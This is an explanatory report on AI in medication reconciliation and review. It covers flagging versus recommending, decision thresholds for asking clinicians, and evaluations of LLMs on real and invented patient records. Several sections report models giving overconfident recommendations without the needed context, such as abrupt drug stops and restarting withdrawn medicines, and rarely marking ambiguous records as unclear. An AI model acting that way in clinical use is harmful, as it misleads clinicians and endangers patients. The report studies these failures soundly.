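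The column showing whether a clinician needs to clarify an entry is also confusing. A tick means no and a cross means yes, so a reader could easily mistake a tick beside "Stop" for approval. One line describes the model as "the final authority", although the rest of the page leaves decisions to the clinician. These faults are easy to fix, and Corti invites users to adapt the text. For example, "Stop" could be replaced with "On the home list only", which gives the same information without giving an instruction.

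### Does every flag imply an action?

A flag implies that someone should look at a difference, but it leaves the patient's treatment open. Flagging is therefore distinct from recommending a treatment, even if nobody would flag a difference without thinking that something should be done about it. The invented patient's bisoprolol is 5 mg on the GP record and in the orders, but 2.5 mg at the pharmacy. After checking, the reviewer might ask the doctor to lower the hospital dose, ask the GP to correct an old entry, or find that the pharmacy record is out of date and leave everything else alone. The same flag is compatible with all three, whereas recommending would mean picking one before the reviewer had checked.

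The objection is stronger when it concerns a whole set of flags. Suppose a program reports only medicines that are missing from the hospital orders. It would flag apixaban and sertraline but not atorvastatin, which the hospital has ordered although the patient hasn't collected any for a year. Each flag would be accurate, but together they would push doctors towards prescribing more. The choice of evidence can have a similar effect. For example, seeing the date of the last apixaban collection will change how a reviewer thinks about the missing order. To stay neutral, a program has to report differences in both directions and show the relevant evidence for each side.

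The four-stage model is also limited because it classifies what the software does, which may be a poor guide to how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agreed that such models may not describe operators' behaviour in complex systems, and that research should move from artificial situations to real working environments. A tired doctor may well treat "not in the hospital orders" as advice to order the drug, even though the wording makes no recommendation.

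### What researchers have automated so far

Published research on AI had hardly touched the decision stage by mid-2024. For a review published in May 2026, Tabja Bortesi and colleagues screened 3,140 records from five databases and the reference lists of selected studies. All 94 studies they included dealt with building the medication history. In 92, the software extracted medicines from text or images. The other two used patterns across many pharmacy lists to infer likely omissions from individual lists. Tabja Bortesi and colleagues counted this as building the history, although someone reviewing medicines on a ward would probably receive the result as a "probable omission".

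The two studies that also compared lists were the Cincinnati study and one describing a web application. The application showed patients the medicines that AI had extracted from their records, let them confirm or add to the list, and flagged the differences. Of the 94 studies, only this one reached usability testing, and the rest went no further than developing models on existing data.

The data also differed from what a reviewer works with. Clinical notes were used in 67 studies and images in 21, mostly photographs of pills, but only three used pharmacy records. Nearly two thirds of the studies used public benchmark datasets. Of the 72 that worked with free text, nine tried to identify changes to a medicine and their context, such as when a drug was stopped and by whom. A reviewer would most want that information when deciding whether a difference was intentional.

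The review's finding that nobody had automated resolution shows a gap in the published research, but it provides little evidence about what hospitals are already using. The search ended in June 2024, so it missed most of the work with large language models. By April 2026, according to Pator, such models were beginning to be deployed for reconciliation. The reviewers read only papers in English and excluded tools that run purely on fixed rules, along with studies of single drug classes, adherence, side effects and allergies. They also note that companies may sell AI systems for reconciliation that no researcher has evaluated.

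To fill that gap, Tabja Bortesi and colleagues want researchers to develop models that combine notes, orders, medication timelines and even communication between staff to infer what the prescriber intended and recommend an action. They suggest focusing on high-risk medicines, such as drugs that prevent clots. One of their reasons is that clinicians resolve discrepancies inconsistently, which may help explain why reconciliation has not shown clear safety benefits. They describe the aim as "augmentation, not replacement", with people continuing to verify the output. In the table above, this corresponds to recommending one action rather than making a change automatically, though even a recommendation may alter how the law treats the software.

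The reviewers identify training data as the main obstacle, because records rarely state what a clinician intended. Adding that information afterwards may not work well. When an Australian panel judged discrepancies after the event, agreement about intention was not far above chance, so a model trained on such judgements would learn from unreliable answers. It would be better for clinicians to enter more structured information at the time, starting with high-risk drugs, as the reviewers propose. But if doctors recorded why they stopped a drug when they stopped it, a flag that displayed the reason would often let whoever checks it resolve the discrepancy without a recommendation.

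## Why can the lists alone not show which entry is right?

Without a recorded reason for a difference, a reviewer usually cannot tell from the two entries which is right. The argument runs as follows:

1. To resolve a discrepancy, someone has to know what the patient takes, what the prescriber intended, why anything changed, and what treatment is appropriate today.
2. Medication lists seldom record these things.
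3. Different histories can therefore leave identical lists.
4. Some of those histories call for different treatment.
5. A program that reads only the lists has no basis for telling those histories apart, so whatever it recommends will be wrong for some patients.

A more capable program can make better guesses about which history is most likely, but no program can distinguish between two patients with identical lists from the lists alone.

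Reviewers can sometimes act before they have all four facts. If a patient is bleeding heavily, nobody should give apixaban, whatever the reason it is missing from the orders. But someone still has to find out the reason before the patient goes home, because it affects whether to restart the drug and what the GP record should say.

### Four histories behind one missing drug

At least four histories could explain why apixaban is on the invented patient's GP record but not in the hospital orders.

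| What happened | Who knows | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| The admitting doctor held apixaban because the fall may have caused bleeding | The admitting doctor | Keep holding it, and set a time to review the decision |
| A specialist stopped it months ago and nobody updated the GP record | The specialist, and perhaps the patient | Leave it off and correct the GP record |
| The patient gave it up | The patient | Find out why, then discuss restarting it or using something else |
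| The admitting doctor overlooked it | Nobody, until someone asks | Order it, if it is still appropriate after the fall |

The four-month gap in collections makes it more likely that a specialist or the patient stopped the apixaban some time ago. A recent hold or an oversight is still possible, since the patient may have been using another pharmacy. More than one explanation can also be true. The patient may have stopped taking apixaban in the spring, and the admitting doctor may then have forgotten to ask about it.

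The right treatment can also change while the entry stays the same. *Medication not given*, a report by England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, describes an 87-year-old man whose doctors paused apixaban on his first day in hospital because of nosebleeds. The bleeding stopped within days, but the doctors then kept the drug on hold because he was waiting for a chest procedure. Delays to the procedure left him without apixaban for 10 days. Nobody restarted it afterwards as intended, and he had a stroke two days after the procedure. He later died.

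The hospital's prescribing system showed clearly that apixaban was on hold. The investigators judged the original pause appropriate, so the same entry was right on the first day but wrong after the procedure. Staff had not documented how they weighed the risks and benefits of the pause, so the colleagues who took over lacked a shared understanding of it, and the system did not prompt anyone to review the hold.

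The opposite mistake, continuing a drug that was meant to stop, also happens. *Electronic medication systems risk patient safety if not implemented properly*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, reports a case in which a hospital replaced a woman's dalteparin, an injected anticoagulant, with apixaban. After discharge she took both. Software that treated the missing dalteparin as an omission would have recommended that she take both drugs.

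### How often do records give the reason?

Even discharge summaries, which are meant to explain the hospital stay, often leave out the reason for a medication change. *Medication information completeness in discharge summaries from a Norwegian rural hospital* (Garcia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 summaries from 2019. Doctors had given a reason for 59% of the 763 medication changes. The share was highest for stopped drugs, at 72%, and lowest for changed doses, at 50%. Another 32 medicines were missing from the discharge list without explanation.

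This hospital did fairly well compared with others in the research that Garcia and colleagues cite. A British audit of 1,454 summaries found complete documentation for 57% of discontinued medicines and 39% of dose changes, while a smaller Australian audit found no recorded reasons for changes. The Norwegian summaries were much more complete when doctors compiled the medication list with an electronic tool. The tool automatically filled in details such as generic names and strengths, but a doctor still had to supply the reason for a change.

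More information goes missing after discharge. *In-hospital prescription changes and documentation in the medical records* traced 408 prescription changes made in hospital through the records of patients' GPs. 21% were correct in both the prescription overview and the free-text notes, 48% were correct in one of the two, and 31% were missing or wrong in both. A GP's medication list can therefore be out of date even when the GP's notes are correct.

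In *Primary Care Physicians' Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries*, one doctor said that when a drug disappeared from a patient's list during a hospital stay, they could not tell whether the patient had reacted to it, the hospital had judged it unsuitable, or someone had left it off by mistake. Another described patients who knew the hospital had told them to hold a thyroid medicine but did not know why. Asking the patient may therefore not reveal the prescriber's reason.

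### When is it worth asking first?

Even if the lists can't show which history is true, a program could act on the most likely one. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with the time and delay of asking someone who knows. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 30% chance that the omission of apixaban is deliberate. Wrongly resuming it counts as 20 units of harm, since it could cause a serious bleed, and leaving a mistaken omission in place counts as 5. Asking the doctor first counts as 1, for the time and delay, and we assume for now that the doctor's answer is always right.

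| Action | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resume apixaban without asking | 30% × 20 | 6 |
| Leave it off without asking | 70% × 5 | 3.5 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 |

Asking is the cheapest option by a wide margin, although the omission is probably a mistake. To see when that changes, call the chance that the omission is deliberate *p*, the cost of wrongly resuming *E*, and the cost of asking *c*. Resuming without asking costs *p* × *E* on average, so it is cheaper than asking only if *p* × *E* is less than *c*. In other words, it pays only when

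*p* < *c* / *E*

With these figures the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, so a program would have to be more than 95% sure that the omission was a mistake before recommending apixaban without a check. By the same reasoning, leaving apixaban off is better than asking only if the chance of a mistaken omission is below 1/5, or 20%. If the chance that the omission was deliberate is between 5% and 80%, someone should ask.

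A program that can only recommend "resume" or "leave off" would handle much of that range badly. It would choose "resume" whenever the chance of a deliberate omission was below 20%, the point at which the two options have equal expected costs. At a 10% chance, for example, it would choose "resume" because the expected cost is 2, compared with 4.5 for leaving the drug off, but asking would cost only 1.

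The 30% is invented, but it is close to the 28% of admission discrepancies that pharmacists at one hospital found to be intentional and undocumented. The Riyadh researchers classed 73% of discharge discrepancies as intentional. At that rate, resuming the drug without asking would have an expected loss of 14.6, and leaving it off would have an expected loss of 1.35, only slightly more than asking. A program tuned on admissions could therefore give poor advice at discharge, even for the same drug and pair of entries.

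Doctors' answers are sometimes wrong. If one in ten were wrong, in either direction, the expected loss from asking would rise from 1 to 1.95. About a quarter of the answers would have to be wrong before the expected loss from asking equaled that from leaving the drug off.

The rule doesn't always favour asking. If wrongly resuming a medicine carried a penalty of only 2, as it might for a vitamin tablet, the threshold would rise to 50%, and at 30% it would make sense to resume it. The case for asking is strongest where errors do serious harm, as with anticoagulants. It also weakens if the penalties are wrong. Someone who thinks a missed stroke is much worse than a bleed would raise the 5, perhaps to 40. Leaving apixaban off would then be the worst choice, at 28, but asking would still carry a lower penalty than resuming it blindly.

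Urgency changes the calculation because the patient goes without the drug while waiting for a reply. Suppose the patient's stroke risk is so high that, if the omission was a mistake, each hour without apixaban counts as a loss of 1 and leaving it off for the whole stay counts as a loss of 30. With a 70% chance of a mistake, each hour of waiting adds 0.7 to the expected loss. The expected loss from asking is 1.7 if the reply takes an hour, but 9.4 if it takes 12 hours, which is worse than the 6 for resuming without asking.

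In urgent cases, the hospital should first try to get the answer faster rather than act on the software's best guess, because a one-hour reply is much better than either guessing or waiting 12 hours. The reviewer can phone the doctor instead of leaving a message, and go to a more senior doctor if nobody answers. In this example, they have about seven hours before waiting becomes worse than guessing. If the reviewer can't reach anyone who knows the history in time, a clinician may still have to decide without it.

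### Could a language model find the reason in the notes?

The most serious objection is that hospitals hold far more than lists. Jiang and colleagues point out that clinic notes can describe starts, stops and holds that are missing from the structured history of the same visit. An LLM can read years of these notes in minutes, while no pharmacist has time to read them all. If a cardiology letter records that apixaban was stopped after a bleed, the model may well find it, and the reviewer should see it.

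Researchers have worked on part of this problem since at least 2022, when n2c2, a series of clinical language challenges run from Harvard, set a task on medication changes. According to n2c2's *Track 1*, teams had to find every medicine mentioned in a set of clinical notes and decide whether the note discussed changing it. For each change, they also had to identify the action (such as start or stop), whether the note negated it, when it happened, how certain it was, and whether the patient or a physician initiated it.

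*Extracting Medication Changes in Clinical Narratives using Pre-trained Language Models* (Ramachandran, Lybarger and colleagues, 2022) describes the labels as covering the "what", "who", "when" and "how" of a change. There was no label for the reason. The labels would help with the apixaban case because they distinguish a patient's decision to stop the drug from a doctor's. But the action labels have no category for a temporary hold, so "Hold apixaban until the scan" and "cardiology has stopped apixaban for good" would probably both count as a stop by a physician, though only the first patient should restart the drug.

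Even with the notes in front of them, the annotators could not always tell whether anything had changed. Of the 9,012 mentions in the 500 notes, 1,747 involved a change and 679 were undetermined (Abdul-Quddoos, Dong and Qian, 2025, *Systematic Comparative Analysis of Large Pretrained Language Models*). The patient had initiated only 123 of the changes. Patients probably change their medicines more often than that, but a change can appear in a note only if a doctor hears about it and writes it down.

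Abdul-Quddoos and colleagues tested six models, and the best got all five labels right for about 30% of changes. These were small, older models, and current LLMs should do much better. But work from 2026 also suggests that recognising what happened to a drug is harder than recognising the drug. In an audit of 582 valid mentions from Jiang and colleagues' clinic notes, the drug label was correct for 92% and the action label for 53%, although identifying actions was a secondary aim of their system.

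The reason for a discrepancy is often missing from the notes, as Tabja Bortesi and colleagues recognised. This is a harder problem than the lack of a label for the reason, because a more capable model could read a reason that had no label. A doctor who pauses a drug may see no need to explain why, and one who forgets a drug cannot document having forgotten it. When the notes give no reason, the omission could therefore be either a sound decision or an oversight.

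### What notes reveal about what patients take

Notes can show when patients are not taking their medicines as prescribed. Liang, Suresh and Chen (2025), in *Revealing Treatment Non-Adherence Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Using Large Language Models*, studied 3,623 patients with high blood pressure in San Francisco. They took the prescriptions from one visit and had GPT-4o read the notes from a later one. The model identified 786 patients (21.7%) who were not taking their medicines as prescribed. Most of them had missed their treatment, and 237 had taken a different dose. A prescription list would have shown all of these patients as taking the drug.

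Physicians checked 50 pairs of visits that the model had labelled non-adherent and 50 that it had labelled adherent. The model was wrong about four in each group, which gives the reported 92% precision and recall. But that recall holds only for a sample split evenly between the two labels. If 8% of all the pairs labelled adherent were wrong, the model would have caught only around three quarters of the documented cases of non-adherence across all pairs.

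Some of the errors are particularly relevant to reconciliation. When a hospital had paused a patient's drug and the patient later restarted it, the model sometimes detected the gap in treatment but mislabeled it as non-adherence, while the physicians saw a temporary interruption.

Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method misses anything nobody wrote down. Earlier research they cite puts non-adherence among people with high blood pressure at 40% to 50%, about twice their figure. The gap suggests that a model reading notes would miss many patients who have stopped a medicine, although it isn't a direct measure of what the notes leave out because the populations and methods differ.

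### Do models recognise when a record is unclear?

A model that can't find the answer could still be useful if it reliably reported that the record was unclear. *CareTransition-Audit* (Dasula, Desikan and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. A clinician answered 46 questions about each of 50 discharge summaries, including whether there was a clear plan for restarting any medicine stopped during the stay. The possible answers were yes, no, unclear and, for some questions, not applicable. Eleven LLMs then answered the same questions and were told to choose "unclear" when the information was partial or ambiguous.

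The clinician chose "unclear" 38 times out of 2,300. No model answered "unclear" in more than 26% of these cases, and the clinician agreed with at most 8% of any model's "unclear" answers. Gemini 3 Flash matched the clinician on one of the 38 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two, although both were among the best models overall. Four of the 38 were about restart plans, more than for any other question except the patient's functional status before admission. If a model answers "yes" to the restart question when the plan is ambiguous, the reviewer has less reason to check the plan.

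Dasula and colleagues report that the two models resolved the ambiguity in opposite directions. Gemini answered yes to 20 of the 38 questions and no to 17, while Sonnet answered yes to 15 and no to 20. Those totals are too similar to show much of a pattern. The labels came from a single clinician, and another might have called different cases unclear. Overall, the models rated the summaries as less complete than the clinician did, so they more often reported gaps that weren't there than missed real ones. Newer models may be better at recognising ambiguity, but that needs testing before anyone relies on it.

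### What if the model finds no reason?

If a model searches all the notes and finds no explanation for the missing apixaban, the omission is less likely to be deliberate. How much less likely depends on how often doctors record their reasons. Suppose there are 1,000 patients like the invented one, again with a 30% chance that the omission is deliberate. Assume that doctors record a reason for 72% of deliberate omissions, the Norwegian figure for stopped drugs, and that the model finds every recorded reason.

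No reason is recorded for 84 of the 300 deliberate omissions or for any of the 700 mistaken ones, so the model finds no reason for 784 patients. Resuming apixaban would be wrong for 84 of them, or 11%. The search has cut the risk from 30% to 11%, but that is still more than twice the 5% threshold for acting without asking. To reach the threshold, doctors would have to record a reason for about 88% of deliberate omissions, or more if the model missed some of those reasons.

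## How well do AI systems detect problems, and how well do they recommend changes?

Tabja Bortesi and colleagues found no studies of AI resolving discrepancies, so the nearest evidence comes from medication review, a wider task than reconciliation. A system doing a review usually reads one record instead of comparing several lists, but, as in reconciliation, it has to get from detecting a problem to recommending a change.

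The most detailed test is *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from the UK government's AI unit and several universities ran an LLM on the records of real patients in England's National Health Service (NHS). The LLM detected a problem in every patient who had one, but got both the problems and the remedy entirely right for only about a third of them.

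### How the NHS study worked

The researchers had access to records for 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. They chose 300 patients and excluded 23 because of poor data, leaving 277. The sample was deliberately unrepresentative. One hundred patients had met a prescribing safety indicator, a simple rule that identifies risks such as prescribing an anti-inflammatory painkiller to someone with a peptic ulcer. Another hundred met no indicator but were similar in age, sex, number of medicines and recent GP contact. For the last hundred, who also met no indicator, the researchers chose 50 patients the system had flagged and 50 it had passed.

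The system was gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025, working without drug references or guidelines. It read each record as a timeline of coded entries such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, without free-text clinical notes. It listed the problems it found and proposed an intervention. An experienced clinician assessed the problems and the intervention, and added any problems the system had missed. The clinician saw the same record as the system and the system's answer.

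The researchers needed a clinician because they could not determine the right answers from the codes alone. In the three months after earlier medication reviews by NHS staff, medicines changed at almost the same rate whether the review was coded as finding a problem (30.8%) or finding none (30.2%).

### From finding a problem to fixing it

The clinician found problems that needed action in 206 patients and none in the other 71. The system flagged all 206, a sensitivity of 100% (95% confidence interval 98.2% to 100%). It did not flag 59 of the 71, a specificity of 83.1% (interval 72.7% to 90.1%). The results were much worse when the clinician reviewed the system's output for the 206 patients.

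| What the system had to do | Patients | Share of those who reached this step | Share of all 206 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at least one problem | 206 of 206 | 100% | 100% |
| Identify every problem, with no false ones | 121 of 206 | 58.7% | 58.7% |
| Propose a correct intervention as well | 71 of 121 | 58.7% | 34% |

The 58.7% figure for interventions excludes the 85 patients whose problems the system had already got partly wrong. Among all 206 patients with a problem, it got the whole task right for 71, or about 34%. Normand and colleagues also report fully correct output for 46.9% of all 277 patients. This figure is higher because it includes the 59 patients for whom the right answer was to do nothing.

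The 34% figure comes from a strict measure. Of the 85 patients, 28 had a list of problems that was correct but incomplete, and some of the others may still have received sound advice about their main problem. Of the 50 interventions that fell short at the last step, the clinician judged 46 partly correct and four wrong, though a reviewer would still have to work out which part of each partly correct intervention to reject.

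The 100% figure, by contrast, is lenient, because the system only had to identify one correct problem per patient. The researchers also ran the system repeatedly and had another LLM compare its answers with the clinician's findings. Counted problem by problem, the system found about 57% of what the clinician had found, and about 69% of the problems it reported were on the clinician's list.

Recommendations were much better when a simple rule covered the problem. In 52 patients, the clinician agreed that a safety indicator had flagged a real problem. The system identified that problem in 43 of them and proposed a correct intervention in 40. The remedy is fairly obvious when, for example, a patient with a peptic ulcer is taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller. But the clinician disagreed with the indicators in about 30% of cases, so action may not be needed even when a rule applies on paper.

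The system also did worse with more complicated patients. On a combined score from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

### Why the recommendations failed

Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five types.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when the record left something open | 51 | Withhold methotrexate because of an interaction, without consulting the specialist |
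| Guideline applied without allowing for the patient | 49 | Restart four medicines in a frail 80-year-old |
| Misunderstanding of how care works in practice | 30 | Stop one of two ramipril tablets as a duplicate |
| Factual error | 25 | Treat Monomil XL, a heart medicine, as an opioid |
| Right aim, unsafe way of getting there | 23 | Stop amitriptyline at once |

By this count, 153 of the 178 failures (86%) concerned context and 25 were errors of fact. The boundary between the two is debatable. In one case, the system advised replacing two perindopril tablets with a single 6 mg tablet, which does not exist. Whether a tablet exists is a fact about the drug, but the researchers classed the failure as a misunderstanding of practice. Still, a drug dictionary would not have prevented most of the failures.

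The ramipril case resembles the furosemide problem in the invented patient. A 56-year-old woman had prescriptions for 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood pressure drug. The system flagged the prescriptions as duplicates and recommended stopping the 1.25 mg tablet, which would have cut her dose by a third. The clinician judged that she was meant to take both, because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model made this mistake even though the researchers' instructions included a warning that duplicate prescriptions are often a deliberate way to reach a dose.

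The frail woman had coronary heart disease, heart failure and chronic kidney disease, and her recorded risk of death was 69%. She had stopped aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta blocker nine months earlier. The system flagged all four as omissions and recommended restarting them. The clinician regarded the withdrawal as appropriate end-of-life planning, though restarting the medicines might have been right for a younger, fitter patient. Here too, the model's instructions had included a warning that preventive medicines may not be worth starting in very frail patients.

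This case also shows how much the marking depended on inference. The coded record didn't include the woman's goals of care, so the clinician presumably inferred the reason from her condition. That inference was probably correct, but four medicines can also disappear from a record by mistake. A flag saying that she had stopped all four nine months ago would have been accurate in either case.

The amitriptyline failure came from how quickly the system said to stop the drug, not from an unknown reason. A 76-year-old woman with cognitive impairment and constipation was taking 10 mg a night, and the drug can make both conditions worse. The system spotted this and recommended stopping it immediately and starting a safer alternative such as sertraline. The clinician agreed that she should come off amitriptyline, but over several weeks, so the instruction was unsafe even though the system had identified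 the right problem and the right drug to stop.

Some of the failures may have come from how the researchers set the task. Their instructions demanded a specific action, such as "Stop diltiazem", and ruled out a referral that did not say what should happen. The researchers did not want the model simply to tell everyone to seek advice, and they acknowledge that these instructions may have encouraged overconfidence.

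The system acted before gathering information it needed in 42 of the overconfidence failures and in 12 of the failures where it had the right aim. Together these make up 30% of the total. A system that could answer "ask the rheumatologist before changing the methotrexate" might have avoided some of them. But a commercial product that must always name an action would impose the same constraint on the model.

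### Harm, repeated runs and the clinician's judgement

An experienced clinician rated the harm that each failure would probably have caused if staff had followed the advice without checking it. The clinician rated 48.3% of failures as causing no harm, 43.5% as causing mild harm, and 7.5% as causing moderate harm, which covers extra treatment and permanent injury. In the one potentially severe case, the system advised a patient with heart failure to stop verapamil immediately, without establishing that the patient was taking it to control their heart rate. The clinician rated none of the failures as likely to cause death.

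About one failure in twelve could have done more than mild harm. This is fairly reassuring for GP care, where most medicines are long-term and a bad recommendation often takes time to have an effect. Normand and colleagues suggest that medication review may carry fewer risks of catastrophic harm than emergency prescribing. Failures may be more dangerous during a hospital admission, because patients are acutely ill and a few days without an anticoagulant can matter.

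The system's answers also varied when it was rerun on the same patient record. The researchers ran it ten times per patient and scored each answer from 0 to 1. A patient's best and worst scores differed by an average of 0.55, and only 27 of 190 patients had highly consistent scores.

The decision to flag was more stable, at least for patients with problems. If the system flagged a patient once, it did so again 96.4% of the time, but patients it initially passed stayed clear only 62.9% of the time. The clinician had agreed that none of the 59 patients it passed needed an intervention, so the later flags must have been either false alarms or real problems that the clinician overlooked after seeing a clean result.

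The second possibility is serious because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect known as anchoring. To try to measure it, Normand and colleagues used the repeated runs to calculate how often the system would agree with its own earlier verdicts on whether to intervene. It would agree for 87.8% of patients, while the clinician had agreed with those verdicts for 95.7%. They take the 7.9-percentage-point difference as the minimum effect of anchoring.

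That estimate is shaky because a system can be right more often than its runs agree with each other. If each run is right 93% of the time and the errors fall at random, two runs will both be right or both be wrong 0.93² + 0.07² = 87% of the time. The clinician's higher agreement could therefore partly reflect good performance by the system. Some anchoring is still likely given the design, and it would have inflated the 100% sensitivity most. Even so, the clinician found fault with the output for more than half of the patients.

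The study also had no human comparison, so it does not show for what share of the 206 patients a second clinician, working alone, would have fully agreed with the first. The Australian panel's poor agreement about discrepancies suggests that the figure could be well below 100%.

### Do other tests show the same gap?

Sensitivity can be high without anchoring. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a small model from 2025, on 213 outpatient prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital and gave it the drugs' package inserts. Senior pharmacists who had not seen the AI's output provided the reference answers. The model flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions and 15 of the 151 appropriate ones, a specificity of 90.1%.

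The model also helped two junior pharmacists, who caught 55% of the inappropriate prescriptions on their own and 98% with its help. Their average time per prescription fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes. They dismissed ten of the model's 15 false alarms but accepted the other five, possibly because of automation bias. Senior pharmacists would probably have gained less, since they miss fewer inappropriate prescriptions on their own.

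This was an easier task than reviewing a GP record. The median prescription had two drugs, and the errors all concerned indications, doses or duplicates. The sample had no clinically significant drug interactions or confirmed contraindications, so the study could not measure how well the model detects them. The model also had no information on allergies, kidney function or earlier medicines, so it could check whether a dose matched the package insert, but often not whether the dose suited the patient.

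Detection looks much worse in Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), *Performance of large language models in prescription review*. In April 2026 they gave five chatbots 100 prescriptions containing 270 known problems, taken from a Chinese competition for pharmacists. Kimi found the most problems, at 70%, and ChatGPT the fewest, at 45%, though they tested ChatGPT with gpt-4o-mini, which was already old.

Most of the contrast with the NHS study probably comes from how problems were counted. Huang and colleagues counted every problem, while the NHS study's 100% required the system to find only one per patient. The NHS system's problem-by-problem figure of 57% is in the middle of the chatbots' range. Huang and colleagues' main score also ignored false alarms, so a chatbot could improve it by listing every conceivable problem.

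The chatbots did best on problems they could find by checking the prescription against a rule. On average they detected 78% of unsuitable dosage forms and routes, but only 41% of drugs that did not fit the diagnosis. A model has to work out why the patient is taking a drug to recognize that it does not fit the diagnosis.

Unlike these prescription tests, *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) required answers to include a remedy. The researchers planted 91 errors in 40 invented cases from 16 specialties and had six hospital pharmacists review cases with and without an LLM. An answer counted as accurate only if it identified the drug and the problem, proposed an acceptable action and posed no significant risk to the patient.

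The pharmacists were accurate on 46% of the errors when working alone and 61% when working with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the five models the researchers had tried. The model alone was accurate on 51%. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), which is unsurprising with six pharmacists. On errors that could do serious harm, the model was accurate 52% of the time alone and 66% with a pharmacist.

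The model did not help with every type of error. On dosing errors, pharmacists' accuracy fell from 52% alone to 43% with the model. About two thirds of the problems the model reported on its own were not on the experts' list, so pharmacists had a lot to reject. Because the score combines detection and recommendation, it does not distinguish missed problems from those that were found but given a poor remedy. The results are weak evidence that an older model could help pharmacists with the whole task.

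Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, compared 18 models from late 2024 to mid-2025 with 27 pharmacists, using cases from Chinese training textbooks. On questions with one correct option, the best model scored 94% and the most senior pharmacists scored 90%. On short-answer questions, which required identifying the type of error and recommending an intervention, the best model scored 0.43 out of 1 and the most senior pharmacists scored 0.32.

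Scores were lower on short answers partly because of the marking. An answer that named the wrong type of error got zero, and part of the remaining score depended on how closely the wording matched the textbook's, so a score of 0.43 does not mean that 43% of the interventions were right. But the pharmacists' scores also fell, and the best models still scored higher than they did. On paper cases, at least, pharmacists as well as AI systems have difficulty moving from detecting a problem to recommending a change.

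The worst results come from a test in which models wrote entire treatment plans. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, Chase, Most and colleagues (2025) gave four models seven invented intensive care cases and had each model write an updated medication list for every case. Seven critical care pharmacists rated every list without knowing which model wrote it, so each model received 49 ratings.

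| Model | Ratings that reported a life-threatening recommendation | Medicines the pharmacists would continue, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.3% | 67.3% |
| Llama-2-70b | 28.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38.8% | 59.7% |
| Claude-2 | 57.1% | 54.6% |

In one case, a model recommended 250 mL of highly concentrated saline, when the usual amount is 30 mL. The percentages are shares of ratings, and the pharmacists did not always agree about what was life-threatening. GPT-4's 16.3% comes from eight life-threatening ratings spread over three of its seven regimens. If every pharmacist had rated those three as life-threatening, there would have been 21.

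Chase and colleagues ran the test in autumn 2023, although the paper appeared in November 2025, so its error rates are very weak evidence of how current models perform. The results do show that a model can match drugs with plausible doses and routes and still write a dangerous plan.

### Would better models close the gap?

No published test of medication review appears to cover the frontier models of late 2026. The NHS study compared only models small enough to run inside its secure research environment. The 120-billion-parameter model scored 0.459, compared with 0.334 for a 20-billion-parameter version. When the larger model was set to reason for longer, its score fell to 0.435. The scoring may have favoured the original setting, because the clinician had worked out the correct answers while looking at that setting's output.

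Two tests from 2026 include stronger models. In the first, *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues wrote 467 questions based on published safety rules and put them to 28 models. Some questions describe a single patient and ask which recommendation applies. Others come from sets in which one detail, such as age or kidney function, changes so that a rule starts or stops applying. A model that has only memorised "this drug is risky in older people" will fail when the patient is too young for the rule.

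Every model, including the one from the NHS study, did worse on the questions with a changed detail, and average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 45.1%.

| Model | Single patients | Questions with a changed detail | Both patients in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 79.6% | 56.8% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 52.5% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 69.9% | 48.3% |

The models often kept a warning after the detail that justified it was gone. They frequently mentioned the new detail in their explanations but did not change their answers. This looks very similar to the case of the frail woman, in which the NHS system applied a sound guideline that did not suit her. Missing context cannot explain the models' errors, because each question contained everything needed to answer it.

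Better models can evidently reduce this kind of error. When a warning no longer applied, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 55.9% for gpt-oss-120b. But newer models are not always better, as GPT-5.2 was right only 42.6% of the time. The models in the test that were trained on medical text averaged 38.3% on the questions with a changed detail, below the 45.5% average for general models with public weights.

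The second test, *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is closer to real prescribing. It uses 1,547 moments from American hospital records at which a doctor ordered medicines. For each, a model received the patient's history, allergies, home medicines, test results and earlier orders. It then had to pick the doctor's actual orders, each specifying a drug, dose and route, from a list that also contained five wrong options.

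The best of 16 models, again Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose exactly the right set of drugs 46.1% of the time. One extra or missing drug made the whole answer wrong. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit, was 77.1 out of 100. A physician checked 95 of the options counted as wrong and judged 92 clearly inappropriate for the patient. In their case studies, Chen and colleagues traced errors to models overlooking information in the record or failing to draw a conclusion from it.

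Part of the gap comes from poor use of information the model already has, and this part should shrink as models improve. Several of the NHS failures are of this kind. For example, an 84-year-old woman's antibiotic prescription included a note telling her to stop simvastatin during the course. Despite the note, the system assumed she was still taking simvastatin and recommended stopping it immediately.

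Other failures would remain even with a better model because the record lacked the necessary facts. A 32-year-old woman had a pregnancy recorded five months earlier and was still getting the contraceptive pill. The system recommended that she stop the pill immediately, but she might have lost the pregnancy, and the record did not show whether she had. A better model could notice the uncertainty and recommend finding out, which would be a real improvement, but it could not determine from the record whether she was pregnant.

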